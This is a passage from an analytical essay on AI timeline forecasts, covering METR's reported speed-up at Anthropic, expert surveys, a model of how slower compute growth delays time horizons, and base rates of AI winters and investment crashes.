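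The forecasts changed again in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November below 4%. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

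The new date assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is a large assumption when Anthropic has just delayed a training run and its chief executive wants a law to slow the whole industry. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, so the forecast changes from "probably" to "probably not". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also puts the chance below 50%, and adds in *Quickly, There's No Time* that all these dates would move later if companies or governments limited the pace.

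Surveys of experts give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree such AI exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

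The experts put the chance that such AI arrives this century at 80%, and the 2050 date applies only if it does. Taken at face value, their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), though medians from a group of people don't multiply exactly. The year by which they think it more likely than not must therefore be later. The 2050 date leaves out the other 20%, which includes permanent bans, collapses and very long stalls.

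In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and told them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 when the same question was asked a year earlier. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the 50% date was 2116. The change of wording moved the date by 69 years, so the survey is far too imprecise to show how much the assumption of undisrupted science matters.

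Forecasts on the site Metaculus don't exclude the possibility that a war or crash delays AI. Users score worse if one delays AI past their forecast, so they have a reason to allow for it. In late July 2026, their median date was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. But a modest chance of a long delay barely changes the median, which the site uses as its headline date.

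Tsvi Benson-Tilsen allows for interruption more openly than most. In 2023 he gave a 3–10% chance that within about 10 to 15 years there would be AI that changes the world as humans have, and a 40–45% chance that it would come in the following 45 years or so, with a median around 2075. That leaves roughly half of the probability for later dates or never. His main reasons are that civilisation might collapse and that such AI might be extremely hard to build. He also sees a small chance that people agree not to build it for a long time. He would have put the median later if he had thought an AI winter more likely, but he expected language models to earn a lot of money.

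### Time horizons if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency follows Jones's equation from growth theory, but with computing power for experiments in place of researchers. In the long run it therefore grows λ/β times as fast as that computing power. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total,

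*growth rate of horizon* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × *growth rate of compute*

where ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and his co-authors put ε at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Multiplying these out, 1% more compute of both kinds eventually raises the horizon by about 0.9%.

Horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025, so the paper concludes that ε has been constant. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of horizons, so a horizon that doubled every 7 months would double every 14.

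The paper checks whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in compute. A single value of ε explains about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient amount of data. This is decent support for a constant ε, but it comes from only two families, and the largest models gain a little less from extra compute than the formula predicts.

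The forecast compares two futures. In one, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In the other, it follows the company's own spending projections from 2025, which imply similar growth until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. The delays are the differences between the two:

| What the AI can do | Delay |
|---|---|
| Tasks of one week, half of the time | 2 years |
| Tasks of one month, half of the time | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
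| Tasks of one month, 80% of the time | 7 years |
| Tasks of one week, half of the time, if ε falls as compute grows | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after 2028. The last row uses a version of the model in which each increase in compute helps less than the one before. Each milestone then needs more compute, so the slowdown affects more of the progress towards it.

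These delays depend heavily on the assumed link between compute and algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at their present rate regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of horizons by only about a quarter, and the doubling time would rise from 7 months to a little over 9. If compute stopped growing altogether, progress would continue at about half speed in this case, but would gradually stop under the paper's assumption.

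Hiring more researchers does little to offset slower growth in compute, according to a model by Whitfill and colleagues. When they assumed that algorithmic progress depends on OpenAI's staff as well as its compute, and that the staff keeps growing by 60% a year, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45%.

AI systems that do research could matter much more, but the paper excludes them by assumption. It says its forecasts hold only until AI can speed up progress without more compute. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point may be close. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic was using more compute, but METR ruled this out as the source of the doubling. METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, progress at Anthropic is no longer proportional to compute.

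That isn't enough to dismiss the delays. Much of METR's evidence is still secret, and nobody has seen how well Anthropic's AI researchers would do if the compute for their experiments stopped growing. A four-year delay is a reasonable guess if AI still can't do most of the research, but probably too long if it can.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overstate how long a research task AI can do in real companies. In his analysis of OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Whenever an AI reaches a one-month horizon on METR's tasks, it might therefore be much less useful than its score would lead us to expect.

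### Is a bust due?

Forecasters can also allow for a stall by counting how often AI has stalled before. By the usual account, the field has had two AI winters in 70 years, or one every 35 years. That rate suggests that the chance of another beginning is about 3% a year, or about 26% over ten years.

The rate depends on what counts as a winter. If Haigh is right that the first one never happened, it falls to 1.4% a year. Counting the collapse of machine translation in 1966 and the abandonment of neural networks after 1969 as separate winters raises it to nearly 6%. A new winter can't begin during an old one. By the usual dates, 1974–80 and 1987–93, the field spent about 12 years in winter, and leaving those years out raises the rate from 3% to 3.4%.

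Two winters are also too few to estimate the chance of another precisely. Even if everyone agreed on the count and the chance never changed, two winters in 70 years would be compatible with a yearly chance between 0.3% and 10% (a 95% confidence interval). The chance of a winter in the next decade would then be between 3% and 66%.

The past rate may not apply to today's field, since its money comes mostly from companies and investors rather than a few government agencies. Counting big investment booms instead, such as those in railways and telecoms, would give a much higher rate. But people remember those booms partly because they ended badly, which biases that rate upwards.

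The comparison with business cycles is even less useful for timing, because the cycles are irregular. American expansions since 1945 have lasted from one year to almost eleven. Glenn Rudebusch of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found in 2016 that an 80-month-old expansion was about as likely to end soon as a 40-month-old one. The length of an AI boom is therefore not by itself a reason to think that a bust is due.

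Assuming that AI winters recur at a fixed interval can produce badly wrong forecasts. The two winters began 13 years apart, in 1974 and 1987. Projecting that gap forward would have put the start of further winters in 2000 and 2013, but the field was only starting to recover in 2000, and the modern boom had just begun in 2013.

Growing debt and other changes that often come with a long boom can raise the chance of a bust. A forecaster who thinks a bust is likely in 2027 should cite evidence about AI companies now, such as CoreWeave's borrowing costs or OpenAI's missed revenue targets, rather than an average over 70 years. Even that evidence doesn't make the date certain.

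### Ten years of progress, with busts

A hypothetical example shows how a yearly chance of a bust affects a forecast. Suppose a milestone needs ten more years of progress at the current pace, and each normal year has a 5% chance of starting a bust. A bust lasts six years and slows progress to a third of its usual speed, so the field makes two years' worth of progress in that time and falls four years behind.

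The chance of ten years without a bust is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The median arrival is therefore still ten years away, exactly as if busts were impossible. But in 37% of cases the milestone arrives at least four years late. (A bust that begins in the tenth year costs only two years, because the work is nearly finished.)

| Chance that a bust begins, per year | Arrives in 10 years | Median | At least 4 years late | Average |
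|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 10 years | 24% | 11.1 years |
| 5% | 60% | 10 years | 37% | 11.8 years |
| 10% | 35% | 14 years | 61% | 13.5 years |

The median stays the same until the yearly chance of a bust reaches about 7%, and then it jumps. So forecasters who give only a median could take the risk of a bust seriously and still publish the same date as someone who ignores it. Readers also need forecasters' later dates, such as the year by which they give a 90% chance, to see what they think about a stall.

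The example leaves out Todd's point that companies have already paid for much of the next couple of years' growth in compute. If a bust took two years to slow progress, one that began after the seventh year would cause less delay, and the share of cases at least four years late would fall from 37% to 30%.

It also assumes that each bust delays progress but does not permanently slow it. If a bust began after five years and progress stayed at a third of its old speed from then on, reaching the milestone would take 20 years instead of 14.

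### People who have forecast a crash

Few people have forecast an AI crash in terms precise enough to check. One researcher on AI governance did so in March 2023, giving a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030 and defining it as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global investment in AI. The definition is clear enough that people with opposite views should agree on whether an AI winter has happened.

The researcher was replying to William Eden, who thought an AI winter was coming because AI was unreliable, wouldn't be very profitable and would run short of hardware. Eden doubted that the world's available compute would grow more than another hundredfold. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it had already grown about 80-fold by late 2026, and many more data centres were under construction.

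The researcher expected products like ChatGPT to be profitable within a year or two, but OpenAI was still losing money in late 2026. However, its revenue reached $3.7 billion in 2024, far more than the $1 billion it had forecast, and this was enough to keep investors interested. No winter by the researcher's definition had begun by early December 2026, which fits a 5% forecast but would fit a 30% forecast nearly as well.

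In 2025 a forum writer gave a 70% chance of an AI crash by August 2029. The writer defined a crash as a large reduction in AI investment together with a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices, both lasting at least three months. The writer's reasons included OpenAI's losses, cheap competition from DeepSeek and a possible American recession.

If the risk is the same every year, a 70% chance by August 2029 is about one in four each year, and a 5% chance by 2030 is less than one in a hundred each year. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a three-month dip in investment could meet the forum writer's, while the researcher's requires yearly investment to halve. But most of the gap is a real disagreement, and the base rate of 3% lies between the two annual figures.

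By early December 2026, the share-price half of the 70% forecast was well on its way to coming true, although share prices had been falling for only two months. According to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026), the Nasdaq index fell 5.28% on a single Friday in November, and seven of the largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in value in about six weeks. Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026) adds that chip shares had fallen 43% after doubling, and that CoreWeave's shares had returned to roughly their original offer price.

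The investment half had not happened, as the largest companies' spending plans were unchanged. The forum writer never said how large a "large reduction" is, so people could still argue about whether a small cut counts. James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal thinks a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but that nobody can yet tell whether a bigger bubble around all of AI is deflating too.

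AI's finances and its technical progress can diverge permanently. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, sees the sell-off as a judgement on how companies pay for AI, and thinks the technology can thrive while many of the firms financing it falter. Forecasts therefore need separate terms for share prices, investment and technical progress, since a crash may not lead to a stall.

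### The odds after 2030

Kokotajlo expects "a bit of an AI winter" if AI hasn't transformed the economy by the end of the decade. The largest training run cost perhaps $3–5 million in 2020, and costs rose around 300-fold over the next five years. Another such rise would bring the cost to about $500 billion in 2030, and he thinks technology companies couldn't afford to keep scaling up after that. Progress would then taper off, and advanced AI could take a long time to arrive. Since November he has expected the decisive advances in 2027, so he now considers this outcome the less likely one.

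The reasoning applies to anyone who doesn't know how much computing advanced AI needs. Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement is between one and 10 billion times today's level, counting better algorithms as extra compute. The forecaster considers each of the ten tenfold steps in that range equally likely to contain the requirement. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, developers would cover about 12% of the range each year, and 47% from 2027 through 2030.

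If none of that is enough, and compute and algorithms each improve by only 50% a year from 2031, developers would cover 3.5% of the original range each year and need another 15 years to cover the rest. Given failure before 2031, the chance of success that year would be under 7%, compared with 22% at the old pace.

A forecaster can reasonably expect advanced AI either quite soon or much later, and give each year just after 2030 lower odds than each year just before it. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by 2030, the forecaster should push the expected date many years later.

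The yearly odds would drop less if the missing ingredient is an idea, because researchers could still run a vast number of experiments with flat compute. The same is true if Benson-Tilsen is right that original thinkers are the scarce input. In both cases, the yearly odds before and after 2030 would be closer than Kokotajlo's argument implies, and a slowdown in compute would be a weaker reason to push the date back.
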